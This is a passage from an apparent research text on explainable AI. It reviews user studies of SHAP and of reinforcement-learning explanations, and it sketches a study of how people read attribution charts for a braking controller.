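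People with more technical experience also had trouble. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two explanation tools, including the SHAP software. The task was to find common problems in data and models with the tools. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much and misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. An engineer who can run the software may still need training to read a chart of attributions.

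*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two other kinds of explanation on 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. Like saliency maps, attributions of an action point to parts of the observation without giving the agent's expected rewards, so they may also need to be shown with other information.

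A study of the braking controller could show one group the state, the action and the average action, and show a second group the attributions as well. Both groups would then predict the braking in new states, or try to pick out a controller with a faulty sensor. Asking participants only whether the explanation seems clear would miss the most serious errors. For example, someone might find the chart clear but read 1.625 m/s² as the effect of closing speed, and so underestimate by more than half how much the braking would fall if the gap stopped closing.
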